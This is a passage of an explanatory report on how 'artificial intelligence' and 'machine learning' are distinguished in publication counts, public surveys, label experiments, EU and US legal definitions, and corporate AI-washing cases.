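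Longer keyword lists have similar problems. *Quantifying the Benefit of Artificial Intelligence for Scientific Research* (2023) reports a manual check of 100 papers that contained at least one phrase from a list of AI terms. Seventeen appeared to be false matches.

Researchers may not agree about the label either. For *Exploring user needs in relation to algorithmically constructed classifications of publications*, Sjögårde (2022) interviewed managers at Karolinska Institutet, a Swedish medical university that wanted an overview of its AI research. One said that nobody knew how many researchers worked with AI or machine learning, thought they did, or said they did. A keyword search most directly measures how many say they do. The project leader chose the search terms, which found 353 publications by the university's researchers.

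### The latest counts

The newest broad count of AI publications is in the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). It lists about 102,000 AI publications in computer science in 2013 and 258,000 in 2024, when they made up 40.9% of all computer science publications. In the natural sciences, Stanford HAI counts about 80,150 AI publications in 2025, up from 63,547 in 2024. According to its online summary, AI's share of research output was below 1% in 2010 and is now between 5.8% and 8.8%, depending on the field.

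The report gives machine learning as the largest topic in 2024, at 37%. This is its share of all topic labels, and one paper can have several. The report's chart shows about 196,000 publications labelled as machine learning. If these come from the same 258,000 AI papers in computer science, about three in four of those papers are also machine learning papers. Knowledge-based systems account for about 21,000, or 8%.

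These figures seem to support the nested diagram partly because it is built into the counting method. The program that sorts the papers uses a large map of computer science topics. When it finds a specific topic in a paper, it also adds the broader areas above that topic. If the map places neural networks under machine learning, and machine learning under AI, a paper about neural networks gets all three labels even if its author wrote only "neural network".

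Different editions of the AI Index are also hard to compare. The 2021 edition used the publisher Elsevier's database and about 800 search terms, sorted by importance. A paper got five points for each core term, three for each medium term and one for each minor term, and this score was one of the inputs to a classifier. The 2026 edition uses a different database and a different classifier, so a change in the totals between the two editions may not reflect any change in research.

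Beckert and Kroll (2024), in *Definition of the research and innovation field "Artificial Intelligence"*, reviewed eight studies of this kind and found no standard definition of AI. They complain that people who rank countries often don't disclose what they count. What is counted can matter a good deal, since the share of AI papers with a Chinese author ranged from 35% to 44% across Schoeberl and colleagues' four methods.

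### Whether the label followed the results

People may use the terms interchangeably because nearly all the AI they noticed after 2012 was deep learning. If so, the phrase "artificial intelligence" should have become more common after that year's ImageNet result. If fashion or funding led the change, the phrase should have spread earlier, or independently of the technical results.

Cardon and colleagues found 27,656 publications with the phrase from all years up to February 2018, and Lu and colleagues found 95,835 from 2013 to 2022. Even if all 27,656 had appeared since 2013, at least 68,000 of the later total would have come after February 2018. This rough comparison suggests that in under five years, authors used the phrase in more than twice as many publications as in all the years before.

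This assumes that both searches covered much the same collection, which is uncertain. The Web of Science consists of several databases, and libraries subscribe to different ones. When Liu and colleagues searched two of these databases for the same phrase in February 2020, they found 24,807 records, fewer than Cardon and colleagues had found two years earlier. There was probably a jump after 2018, but the estimate of its size is unreliable.

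AI research under any name grew more evenly. Liu and colleagues count 36,000 AI articles for 2000 to 2004, then 58,900, 102,800 and 195,800 for the next three five-year periods. These are increases of 64%, 75% and 90%, so growth was speeding up both before and after 2012. They see a further boost from 2016.

Before 2018, most researchers who worked on neural networks did not use the phrase "artificial intelligence" in their titles, abstracts or keywords. Cardon and colleagues' connectionist collection has 106,278 publications, but only 27,656 publications of any kind contained the phrase. So at most 26% of the connectionist papers contained it, and the share was lower if any symbolic papers did. This agrees with Hinton's and LeCun's recollections of how people used "AI".

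The order of events is evidence against the idea that the word "AI" became fashionable first and researchers then relabelled their work to match, but it doesn't rule out funding as the cause. By 2018 deep learning had been winning contests for years, and companies and governments had also begun to spend heavily on something they called AI. Either could explain a rise in the late 2010s, and a few totals that each cover several years are too coarse to distinguish between them. Cardon and colleagues call the return of the name a puzzle for historians.

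Keyword lists can also exaggerate the rise. *Oil & Water?* (2024) points out that earlier waves of AI research had a very different vocabulary, so a list based on today's terms will miss much of the older work. Liu and colleagues' list includes "expert system", but their curve starts in 1991, after enthusiasm for expert systems had peaked, so it can't show whether "AI" had been just as fashionable before.

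A better test would track the yearly share of deep learning papers that contain the phrase "artificial intelligence". Suppose there were 1,000 deep learning papers in 2010 and 10,000 in 2020. If 10% contained the phrase in both years, the number with the phrase would rise from 100 to 1,000 without any change in what authors called their work. If the share rose to 30%, there would be 3,000, and the extra 2,000 would reflect a change in what authors called their work.

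The same data could help test the effect of funding. The Web of Science has recorded funding acknowledgements since 2008, and Liu and colleagues found them in about two-thirds of AI articles from 2009 onwards. If funding drove the change, authors with grants from programmes named after AI should have adopted the phrase earlier than authors who used the same methods without such grants.

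## Surveys and experiments on what people take the terms to mean

AI researchers mostly agree on which products count as AI but not on how to define it. Americans now think of chatbots first when they think of AI. In an experiment that compared the labels, people rated "artificial intelligence" as more capable than "machine learning". None of these studies asked people to sort systems into those that learn and those that don't, which would be the best test of whether they can tell the two terms apart.

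People can use two terms for the same thing and still know the difference between them. Calling the logistic-regression spam filter both "AI" and "machine learning" is loose but correct. But a person has confused the terms if they assume that Outlook's hand-written patterns must have been learned from old mail because they are "AI". Someone who understands the difference and someone who doesn't may sound exactly alike until they are asked about a system that is AI but doesn't learn.

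### What AI researchers accept as AI

*Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (Krafft, Young and colleagues, 2019) reports two surveys of AI researchers. In the first, 98 researchers saw pictures and descriptions of six technologies and rated whether each relied on AI, without being given a definition of it. The share who agreed at least somewhat was 93% for Apple's assistant Siri, 80% for cameras that read licence plates, 74% for software that compares police booking photos, 60% for the Roomba robot vacuum cleaner, 11% for an infrared camera and zero for binoculars.

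Krafft and colleagues cite earlier research in which government employees, by contrast, did not class the licence-plate readers or the photo software as AI or machine learning. This looks more like confusion than loose use, because most specialists would call these systems AI. The employees may also have thought of them simply as police equipment.

For definitions, Krafft and colleagues used a scheme from a standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. Human-type definitions compare a machine's thinking or behaviour with a person's. Ideal-type definitions ask whether it reasons correctly or achieves its goals, even if it does so in ways no person would. Only 18 researchers in the first survey wrote a definition, and 13 of them (72%) gave an ideal-type one. In the second survey, 86 researchers chose the best of four definitions:

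| Type | Definition, in short | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Human behaviour | Making computers do things that require intelligence when people do them | Alan Turing Institute |
| Human thought | Machines imitating the processes of human intelligence | Deutsche Telekom |
| Ideal behaviour | Systems that analyze their environment and act, with some autonomy, to achieve specific goals | European Commission |
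| Ideal thought | Computer programming that "learns and adapts" | Google |

About 65% chose one of the two ideal-type definitions. Krafft and colleagues then examined 40 policy documents from governments, companies and other organizations. Fifteen made recommendations about AI without defining it, and 57% of the definitions in the others were human-type. Similarly, the word "human" appeared in 28% of the researchers' own definitions and 62% of those in the documents.

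The gap is moderate, since about a third of the researchers also preferred a human-type definition. Only about 25 documents contained a definition, so each counts for about four percentage points. Krafft and colleagues worry that human-type definitions draw attention to hypothetical future machines and away from systems already in use, but such definitions don't necessarily have this effect. The Turing Institute's definition, for example, covers licence-plate readers, because reading a licence plate takes some intelligence when a person does it.

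These researchers disagreed about a definition but largely agreed on examples, so they were not confused. There is also a sign in the first survey that the terms are used loosely. About one in five respondents had published at the International Conference on Machine Learning, and all but one of the 98 had at some point considered themselves AI researchers. Nearly all the machine learning researchers therefore accepted the wider name, although people who accept it may have been more likely to answer a survey about AI.

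Google's definition goes further than loose use of the terms, because it would make AI and machine learning, the outer two circles of the nested diagram, the same category. A program that neither learns nor adapts, such as the Outlook filter, would not be AI.

### What the public thinks of first

For *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 and asked for the first type of AI that came to mind. Chatbots were the most common answer at 29%, followed by robots and science fiction (8%), images and videos (7%), and generative AI and large language models (6%). Chatbots, images and videos, and generative AI together made up 42% of answers. The full list in Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026) also includes virtual assistants at 2% and driverless cars at less than 0.5%. It has no category for machine learning, so any such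 answers must have been counted under "other" (16%) or another heading.

Pew had never asked this question before, so its figures alone can't show that the meaning of "AI" has narrowed. In an older British survey that Krafft and colleagues cite, 622 people described AI. Of these, 155 (25%) equated it with robots, and 261 (42%) mentioned computers that do things such as learn, think or make decisions. A rough comparison suggests that people now associate AI less with robots and more with chatbots, but the two surveys took place in different countries and asked different questions. The first example someone gives is also weaker evidence of what they take a term to mean than a description is, because somebody who names a robin when asked for a bird still knows that a penguin is one.

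*What Do People Really Think About AI?*, an online analysis, reports a similar result from a test with 500 US adults in October 2025. Half agreed that products that use AI have more benefits than drawbacks. An AI interviewer then asked participants what they had been picturing. According to the analysis, most had been thinking mainly of generative tools such as ChatGPT or Gemini. Talking to an AI interviewer may have brought chatbots to mind, so the true share is probably somewhat lower.

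People give broader answers when asked to explain AI than when asked to name an example. *AI Misconception and Adoption Among Indonesian K-12 Teachers* (2026) asked 132 teachers to write down what they thought AI was. About 55% described technology that mimics humans, which is close to the Dartmouth definition of 1955, and 40% described its uses. The narrowing may affect the examples people think of more than the definitions they give, though one small survey of teachers is weak evidence for this.

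Many people also include learning in their definition of AI. *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (2025) lists "learning", "answering" and "creating" as popular verbs in the US public's definitions. In *From tools to thieves* (2025), which collected metaphors for AI, one person explained that it is "trained by feeding in a large amount of text", or images or sound. This fairly describes how developers train a language model, but it leaves out every system whose knowledge people wrote by hand. Pew may have encouraged people a little to associate AI with learning, because until 2025 it introduced one of its regular questions by describing AI as "designed to learn tasks that humans typically do".

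Someone who has knowingly used only AI systems that were trained on data can reasonably conclude that AI systems are trained on data, so it would be harsh to call this confusion. To find out whether such people are confused, researchers would have to show them a chess program with hand-written rules and ask whether it is AI and whether it learns.

A change in what people picture when they hear "AI" can also distort surveys of their opinions. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) reports a significant shift in acceptance between a survey before the boom and one after it, but acknowledges that people's idea of what counts as AI may have changed between the two. Someone who thought of a route planner in the first survey and ChatGPT in the second could give different answers without having changed their mind about either.

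### Changing only the label

Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021), in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, tested whether the choice of word affects people's judgments. They recruited native English speakers, most of them in Britain, through a website that pays study participants. In the first experiment, 397 participants each saw one of ten terms, including "artificial intelligence", "machine learning", "algorithm", "computer" and "sophisticated statistical model", without a description of any system. They rated six properties on scales from 1 to 5.

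The choice of term affected all six, though by different amounts. It accounted for 44% of the variation in how familiar people found the thing, but only 11% of the variation in how complex they thought it was. The average ratings for "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning" were:

| Property | "Artificial intelligence" | "Machine learning" | Statistically significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
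| Tangible (easy to picture) | 2.89 | 2.15 | yes |
| Complex | 3.76 | 3.79 | no |
| Controllable by people | 3.52 | 3.38 | no |
| Familiar | 2.98 | 2.79 | no |
| Human-like | 2.39 | 2.09 | yes |
| Competent | 4.01 | 3.69 | yes |

The result for human-likeness is the least certain of the three, because it passed only the usual 5% threshold, while the other two passed the stricter 1% threshold. If the two terms made no difference, six independent tests at the 5% threshold would still give at least one false positive about a quarter of the time. With about 40 people per term, the experiment could also have missed small differences in the other three properties.

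Participants also judged whether the thing named would do better or worse than a human at 13 tasks, such as predicting the weather and diagnosing mental illness. No other term's ratings differed significantly from those for "artificial intelligence". Langer and colleagues suggest that comparing each thing with a human may have led people to treat every term as simply "not a human".

The second experiment had 622 participants and described a situation. In one version, a customer service centre rates an employee called Chris by the content and tone of his calls. In the other, a factory tells Chris which machine part to check. Each participant read one version, in which the decision came from a human manager or from a system with one of six labels. For the rating of calls, the label mattered a good deal:

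| Who or what rates Chris | Fairness (1 to 7) | Trust (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| A manager | 5.80 | 4.61 |
| A sophisticated statistical model | 4.05 | 3.67 |
| An algorithm | 3.74 | 3.06 |
| Artificial intelligence | 3.00 | 2.48 |

For the factory job, average fairness ratings were between 5.56 and 5.91 under all six system labels, and the label "statistical model" had the lowest averages for both fairness and trust. The task therefore mattered more than the label. Scores on a seven-question measure of whether the procedure was just, for example whether it was free of bias, did not differ significantly between labels in either situation.

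Whether Langer and colleagues replicated an earlier finding depended on the label they used. In 2018, Min Kyung Lee found no significant difference in trust between a manager and an "algorithm" that assigned work. Langer and colleagues got the same result when they called the system a "computer program" or a "robot", but participants trusted it significantly less than the manager with the labels "algorithm", "automated system", "statistical model" and "artificial intelligence".

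The second experiment did not include the label "machine learning". Langer and colleagues chose a smaller set of labels using a Google program that measures how similar phrases are in meaning. It grouped "machine learning" with "artificial intelligence" and "robot", and they kept only the latter two. Because the program had learned partly from text on the web, the grouping is a small piece of evidence that people use the terms in similar ways.

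In the experiments, changing the term changed people's judgments, so the terms are not fully interchangeable for the public. This doesn't show that people know the difference, since a participant could find "machine learning" less impressive than "artificial intelligence" without knowing what either term means. Langer and colleagues asked participants to explain the term they were given, which would have been a more direct test, but left the answers out of the paper. The experiments also don't show how computer scientists would react. They might ignore the label because they know that some of the terms are interchangeable, or pay more attention to it because they know the differences.

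### How professionals choose between the words

Professionals also describe their work in words they expect the listener to understand. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) reports 57 interviews with people who work in AI, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023. One interviewee, Meera, told her family "I just sell data". Another, Deepak, worked as a data scientist but let relatives think of the job as something like software engineering, because several uncles did that.

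An interviewee called Edward used the terms loosely when arguing that the technology is morally neutral. Edward said in one sentence that a government could use "artificial intelligence" to track dissidents and that "machine learning vision algorithms" could monitor whales. The second term is more specific, but the argument would be the same with either. Anthis and colleagues also treated the terms loosely when they recruited people, counting "deep learning" on someone's LinkedIn profile as a reference to AI. They warn that "AI" may convey less as entrepreneurs and journalists use it to attract attention.

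Hawley describes a similar temptation among researchers. Some call their work AI, willingly or reluctantly, because the public finds "artificial intelligence" most exciting, followed by "machine learning" and then "statistics". Others avoid the term and name the particular method. In Langer and colleagues' study, ratings of competence followed the same order, with 4.01 for artificial intelligence, 3.69 for machine learning and 3.44 for a sophisticated statistical model. But when the system rated an employee's work, people trusted it more if it was called a sophisticated statistical model than if it was called artificial intelligence. A researcher who changes the label to impress people may therefore lose some of their trust.

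Caramiaux and Donnarumma (2020) work in music and human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers. In *Artificial Intelligence in Music and Performance*, they report from their own experience that the term "artificial intelligence" has been replacing "machine learning" since the deep learning breakthrough of 2012. They think "AI" helps people communicate about the technology and creates incentives for research and business, and that "machine learning" seemed too narrow after DeepMind's AlphaGo beat a champion at Go.

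Even so, they prefer "machine learning" for the algorithms they develop, because they find "AI" ambiguous. They say the term originally referred to a symbolic approach but now mostly refers to neural networks, although the Dartmouth proposal covered both.

They tested this preference against their own projects. In *Corpus Nil*, a performance they began developing in 2014, sensors picked up the sounds and voltages of a dancer's muscles. A program used linear regression and other statistical methods to learn the nuances of the movements and turn them into music. They were certain that "machine learning" was the right name, because the program showed no distinctive behaviour of its own.

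In the 2019 performance *Humane Methods*, a deep reinforcement learning program, which learns by trial and error from rewards, kept searching for a deliberately meaningless set of ten numbers. Its progress controlled the music and lights. The makers found the term "machine learning" "constraining" because they wanted to present the program as a social and cultural phenomenon. They gave it a name and talked about it as one of the actors, although they had tried hard not to treat it as human.

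Both programs learned from data or experience, so both are machine learning and AI in the nested diagram. Caramiaux and Donnarumma chose the term for each program based on its role on stage, which fits Hawley's suggestion that a system's purpose may matter more than its algorithm. They could explain how each program learned, so their change of terms was deliberate. Their account can't show how many colleagues changed terms for the same reasons and how many did so without thinking.

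## Definitions in law and claims made in business

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the European Union and the United States define artificial intelligence in similar words, but they differ on how it relates to machine learning. US law treats machine learning as an application of AI, whereas the European Commission holds that some programs that learn from data are not AI. The distinction between the two terms has mattered much less in false advertising cases, because most of the companies that US regulators have punished for exaggerating their AI did not have the software they described.

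### Three definitions of AI

The OECD, whose members are mostly rich democracies, adopted its definition of AI in 2019. The US definition, which Congress enacted in January 2021, is close to that version. The OECD revised its definition in 2023, and the definition in the EU's AI Act, which entered into force in 2024, closely follows the revision.

| | OECD, 2019 | OECD, 2023 | EU AI Act | US Code |
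|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives | set by people | explicit or implicit | explicit or implicit | set by people |
| How the system works | not specified | infers from its input how to generate outputs | infers from its input how to generate outputs | perceives, builds models automatically, uses them to find options |
| Outputs | predictions, recommendations, decisions | the same, plus content | the same, plus content | predictions, recommendations, decisions |
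| Autonomy | varies | varies | varies | not mentioned |
| Adapts after release | not mentioned | varies | possible, not required | not mentioned |

The OECD says it dropped the requirement that people define a system's objectives because language models such as ChatGPT acquire their objectives partly by imitating text and partly from people's feedback. It added "content" to make clear that the definition covers programs that write text or produce images, although it considers content a subset of the other outputs.

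The most important addition is "infers". The OECD explains that a system infers how to generate an output when it computes the output from an input, using one or more models. Its example is a deep network that classifies a photograph by passing the pixels through a long formula. A straight line fitted to data, such as y = 0.33 + 1.5x, also computes an output from an input, with a much shorter formula, so it seems to meet the definition too.

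The US definition is in the U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2024), a chapter that mainly sets up research programmes and advisory bodies. The definition's first sentence follows the OECD's 2019 wording. The second adds that AI systems perceive environments, turn those perceptions into models "in an automated manner", and use the models to work out options. Outlook's hand-written spam patterns arguably fit the first sentence, because they make decisions towards an objective someone set, but they don't fit the second, because no program built a model. Congress did not make clear whether a system must satisfy both sentences. If it must, many classic expert systems might not qualify either.

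The same chapter defines machine learning separately, as "an application of artificial intelligence" that gives systems the ability to learn and improve automatically from data or experience, "without being explicitly programmed". Under this US statute, all machine learning is therefore AI. The last phrase, which is often misattributed to Samuel, is of little use as a test because it doesn't fit even his program. An executive order of October 2023 left it out and defined machine learning as techniques for using data to train algorithms to do a task better, which is close to Mitchell's definition. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but the statute remains in force.

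An older US definition, in a defence act passed in 2018, names particular techniques. According to Aspen Digital's *John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act*, the definition's five elements include systems designed to think or act like humans, such as neural networks; techniques, such as machine learning, that approximate cognitive tasks; and systems designed to act rationally. The definition thus combines the human-type and ideal-type definitions that Krafft and colleagues found in textbooks and policy documents. It also treats neural networks as imitations of people, although the network in a spam filter is not designed to think like a human.

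### What the European Commission leaves out

The AI Act required the European Commission to explain the EU definition. The Commission issued a first version of its guidelines on 6 February 2025 and formally adopted them in July as *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025). They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the definition means.

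Inference is the main test, because most of the definition excludes very little. A system has enough autonomy if it can produce an output that no person controls or specifies exactly, even if a person has to enter the data. It doesn't need to adapt after release, so a network whose weights stay fixed still qualifies.

The Commission reads "infers" differently from the OECD, applying it mainly to how people build a system and not just to how the finished system computes an answer. A system counts as AI if its makers used machine learning or a "logic- and knowledge-based" approach, such as an expert system. Two identical programs can therefore have different legal status. Suppose an insurance clerk writes 20 if-then rules for flagging suspicious claims, and a decision-tree program learns the same 20 rules from old claims. The learned list is probably AI, but the clerk's list probably isn't,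 because people defined all its rules.

The guidelines come close to putting the nested diagram into words. They describe deep learning as a subset of machine learning that uses layered neural networks for representation learning, and list machine learning among the techniques for building AI. But the Commission then leaves out four groups of systems:

- **Systems that improve mathematical optimization.** One example is a learned model that approximates cloud physics or turbulence so that a conventional weather simulation runs faster.
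- **Basic data processing.** Examples are a database query for everyone who bought a product last month, an ordinary spreadsheet, and a chart of total sales.
- **Classical heuristics.** These are hand-written rules of thumb, such as those in a chess program that looks ahead and scores positions with a fixed formula.
- **Simple predictions.** A program might forecast tomorrow's temperature as the average of last week's.

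The Commission concedes that the simple predictors "technically may be classified as relying on machine learning approaches", but excludes them because a basic statistical rule can match their performance. Some machine learning therefore falls outside the legal definition of AI. Even a deep network could be excluded if it were used only to speed up a weather simulation. In that case, the system's purpose determines whether it counts as AI, as Hawley had suggested it might.

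The chess example is more surprising because it also fits Samuel's first checkers program and most of Deep Blue, which many people regard as a landmark of AI. Yet the Commission lists "search and optimisation methods" among the techniques that count as AI. The guidelines are also unclear about expert systems. They call early medical expert systems a prominent example of AI, but later mention "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining how to tell the two apart.

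### Three systems under the EU test

Suppose three companies want to know whether their software is an AI system under the Act. The first filters spam with Outlook's 58 hand-written patterns. The second suggests rents for flats using a linear regression on floor area, fitted to past rents. The third filters spam with a deep network trained on labelled messages.

| Element of the EU definition | Hand-written patterns | Linear regression | Deep network |
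|---|---|---|---|
| Runs on a machine | yes | yes | yes |
| Has some autonomy | yes | yes | yes |
| Adapts after release (optional) | no | no | no |
| Has an objective | catch spam | estimate the rent | catch spam |
| Infers how to generate outputs | no | disputed | yes |
| Produces a listed type of output | decision | recommendation | decision |
| Can influence an environment | yes | yes | yes |

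The three systems differ only in the row about inference. The deep network is easy to classify, because the Commission's example of supervised learning is a spam filter trained on messages that people have labelled.

The hand-written patterns fall outside the definition because recital 12, an explanatory passage in the Act, excludes systems that apply rules "defined solely by natural persons". People write an expert system's rules too, but the program can combine them, whereas each Outlook pattern works alone. If one rule links a fever and a stiff neck to suspected meningitis, and another links suspected meningitis to a particular test, the program can recommend the test although no single rule links it to the symptoms. The distinction is reasonable but not sharp, since the Commission lists "matching" and "sorting" among the operations by which knowledge-based systems reason.

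The linear regression is the hardest to classify. Recital 12 mentions the capability to derive models from data, and a fitted line is a model that a program derived from data. But the Commission excludes systems used to accelerate or approximate established optimization methods, "such as linear or logistic regression methods". This could exclude regression itself or only software that speeds it up. The Commission's explanation supports the first reading, because it says that such models do not go beyond basic data processing and mentions many years of established use as a sign of this. A few paragraphs later, however, the Commission defines basic data processing as involving no learning or modelling at any stage, and fitting a line involves both.

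The logistic-regression spam filter learns from labelled messages, just as the Commission's example of an AI system does, but the Commission appears to exclude logistic regression.

Whether logistic regression counts as AI hardly matters for a spam filter, but it matters for the many banks that use it to score loan applicants. The Act classes AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, and from December 2027 a bank with such a system will have duties concerning its data, documentation and human oversight. If regression isn't AI, a bank that uses it will have none of these duties under the Act, while a rival that replaces its regression with a small neural network will have all of them, even if the two programs give every applicant the same score.

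### The 2026 changes

The Digital Omnibus, which amended the EU's AI Act, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 (law firm Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). It did not change the definition of an AI system. In the final text, the amendments to the Act's list of definitions concern only safety components and company sizes (Council of the European Union, 2026).

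The Omnibus added a list of codes that sorts AI by technology. Authorities will use it to record which kinds of high-risk AI each testing body may assess. The list has separate categories for symbolic AI, machine learning, generative AI and "emerging" technologies, which include agents, and it expressly excludes generative AI from machine learning. That exclusion is wrong as a description of the methods, since today's chatbots run on deep networks trained on data, but it is a sensible way to divide the work because testing a chatbot takes different skills from testing a program that reads X-rays. The arXiv categories separate AI from machine learning for a similar reason.

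In the United States, the name changed but the definition also stayed the same. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or "SI", in the executive branch. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that the change applies to letters, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents. The order defines Super Intelligence as whatever the US Code already calls artificial intelligence.

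In the technology industry, "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical intellect that surpasses people in nearly every field. The White House justified the new name, "Super Intelligence", by citing the abilities of the most advanced systems, but the borrowed definition, read literally, also covers much simpler ones, such as a federal agency's spam filter. The definition may change, because the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal one, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*.

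By early December, agencies were mostly complying but still mixed the terms. Giella found that the State Department's page on Pax Silica, a programme to secure the supply chain for AI, describes it as an effort on Super Intelligence and then uses "AI" four times. The Department of Energy announced awards to advance Super Intelligence, but half of the 12 projects it listed had "AI" in their descriptions. California's governor ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence", and Representative Ted Lieu predicted that Congress would do the same except when referring to models at or near superintelligence. Since the old and new terms have the same definition, official documents can now use them interchangeably without error.

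### Broad definitions and their cost

The main argument for a broad legal definition is that techniques change faster than laws. The Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in 2021, defined AI partly by a list of techniques, including machine learning, symbolic methods and statistical approaches. Legislators dropped the list and adopted wording close to the OECD's, which would still apply if another technique replaced neural networks. Even broad wording can become outdated, though. The OECD had to revise its definition after four years and add the word "content", mainly because generative AI had become popular.

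A broad definition also gives people the same legal protection whatever kind of program affects them. Someone wrongly refused a loan is harmed just as much whether the bank's score came from a neural network, a regression or a list of rules. If a law covered only machine learning, the bank could avoid its duties by using an older method that might be no fairer.

The argument against the definition is that nearly all software turns an input into something that could be called a prediction, recommendation or decision. A route planner recommends a road, and a thermostat's program decides when to heat. If the definition covers such programs, companies have to check them against a law written for much more powerful systems. The Commission's exclusions narrow the definition in response, but they are hard to apply, and the companies with the simplest software may be the least able to afford a lawyer's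 opinion.

The Commission's partial answer is that the "vast majority" of AI systems will face no regulatory requirements under the Act. The definition determines which systems the law might cover, and the risk categories determine which of those are subject to duties. This makes a broad definition much less of a burden, but some burden remains because the Act also requires companies that provide or use AI systems to support their staff's understanding of AI, whether or not the systems are high-risk. The Omnibus weakened this duty but kept it, and companies need not guarantee any particular level of knowledge.

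The broad definition seems the better choice for the EU, provided that legal duties depend on how a system affects people. The argument for excluding regression is weakest for the uses that the law regulates most strictly, because a credit score can do the same harm whichever formula produces it. The US definition was written mainly for research programmes, where a broad definition causes few problems, but officials have since used it for other purposes.

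### False claims about AI

AI washing means claiming that a product uses AI when it doesn't, or greatly exaggerating how much it uses. In March 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) settled its first AI-washing cases, against two investment advisers. Delphia had told clients that it used their data to make its artificial intelligence better at predicting which companies would succeed. The SEC found that Delphia had no such capability and continued to make the claim after admitting to the agency's examiners in 2021 that it had not used the data. Global Predictions had called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor" and advertised "expert AI-driven forecasts". Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions $175,000, without admitting or denying the findings.

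The SEC did not need to decide what counts as AI in either case. Delphia's statement would have been just as false if the company had promised "machine learning" or "statistics", because the program it described did not exist.

The shopping app Nate is a similar case. Its founder, Albert Saniger, raised more than $40 million from investors by saying that the app used AI to complete purchases on any shopping website with a single tap. In April 2025 federal prosecutors and the SEC charged him with fraud. According to the indictment, the share of purchases the app completed automatically was effectively zero, and contractors in the Philippines filled in the order forms by hand. Prosecutors also describe real attempts to develop the technology, so Nate had some AI work to show investors.

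In other cases the product does use AI, and the dispute is about how much it can do. In January 2025 the SEC settled with Presto Automation, which sold a system for taking orders at drive-through restaurants. Presto had said the system eliminated human order-taking, but people had to step in for the vast majority of orders. That April the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, acted against Workado, which advertised a detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The agency cited a test in which the detector was right only 53% of the time on general text. The accuracy claim was false, but the detector was a learned model and so counted as AI under any of the legal definitions.

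Investor lawsuits related to AI have also become more common. Cornerstone Research, a consulting firm, counted 15 US securities class actions with AI-related claims in 2024, up from seven in 2023. This category covers more than AI washing, and a lawsuit does not establish that fraud occurred.

People discussing AI washing still cite a figure from 2019, when MMC Ventures, a London investment firm, reviewed 2,830 supposed AI start-ups in 13 European countries. It found no evidence in about 40% of them that AI was important to what they offered. Those start-ups had not necessarily lied. Other people's databases had classified many of the companies as AI businesses, and the reviewers may have missed technology that a company kept private. MMC also invested in AI start-ups, so it benefited from a reputation for telling real ones from false ones. Fewer start-ups would probably fail the same check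 now, because they can add somebody else's language model to a product in an afternoon.

### New names for companies and jobs

Most relabelling is not fraud. The software company that Thomas Siebel founded in 2009 changed its name from C3 Energy to C3 IoT in 2016, when the "internet of things" was fashionable, and to C3.ai in 2019. Google renamed its research division Google AI in 2018. At Apple's developer conference in June 2023, presenters talked about "machine learning" and avoided "artificial intelligence", but a year later the company launched a set of features called Apple Intelligence. These included new tools for writing text and making images, so the products had changed along with the terminology, but the name also let Apple put its own brand on the popular word.

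Job titles change in the same way. In 2018 the ride-hailing company Lyft renamed its data analysts "data scientists" and its data scientists "research scientists". The work stayed the same, but Lyft was competing for recruits with companies that already gave analysts the grander title. Anyone counting job titles before and after would have seen a sudden, large increase in data scientists at Lyft.

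In January 2025, LinkedIn ranked "AI engineer" as the fastest-growing job title in the United States. Some people with that title would have called themselves machine learning engineers a few years earlier. But in a 2023 essay, "The Rise of the AI Engineer", the developer Shawn Wang used it for people who build products on models that somebody else has trained, and who may never train one themselves. In this sense, AI engineering is a related profession rather than a broader category that includes machine learning engineering, and a company that uses the two titles interchangeably could hire the wrong person.

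### Whether the incentives explain the blur

Companies have good reasons to prefer the term "AI". MMC found that start-ups with an AI label raised 15% to 50% more in a funding round than other technology companies. Some of that difference may reflect higher computing costs or better prospects, so the label itself probably added less than that. Researchers have similar incentives because funders also like the term, as Hinton found.

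But an incentive to use a fashionable word doesn't make it a synonym for the old one. In December 2017 the Long Island Iced Tea Corporation renamed itself Long Blockchain, and its share price more than doubled that day. The two terms didn't become interchangeable, because iced tea and blockchains have nothing in common. A company that renames its machine learning "AI" attracts much less notice, because the new name is also true under most definitions. Companies that do this for money are exploiting an overlap that dates from the 1950s, when researchers classed the same experiments as both AI and machine learning.

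The incentives help explain why "AI" has spread at the expense of the narrower terms. They also account for some public confusion, since a customer who hears about "AI" in advertisements for everything from chatbots to toothbrushes is unlikely to find out which products learn from data.

European law now gives some companies a reason to avoid calling their software AI. A lender could describe its logistic regression as AI to investors but tell a regulator that it is only an established statistical method. The Commission's wording is loose enough that both descriptions might be defensible.
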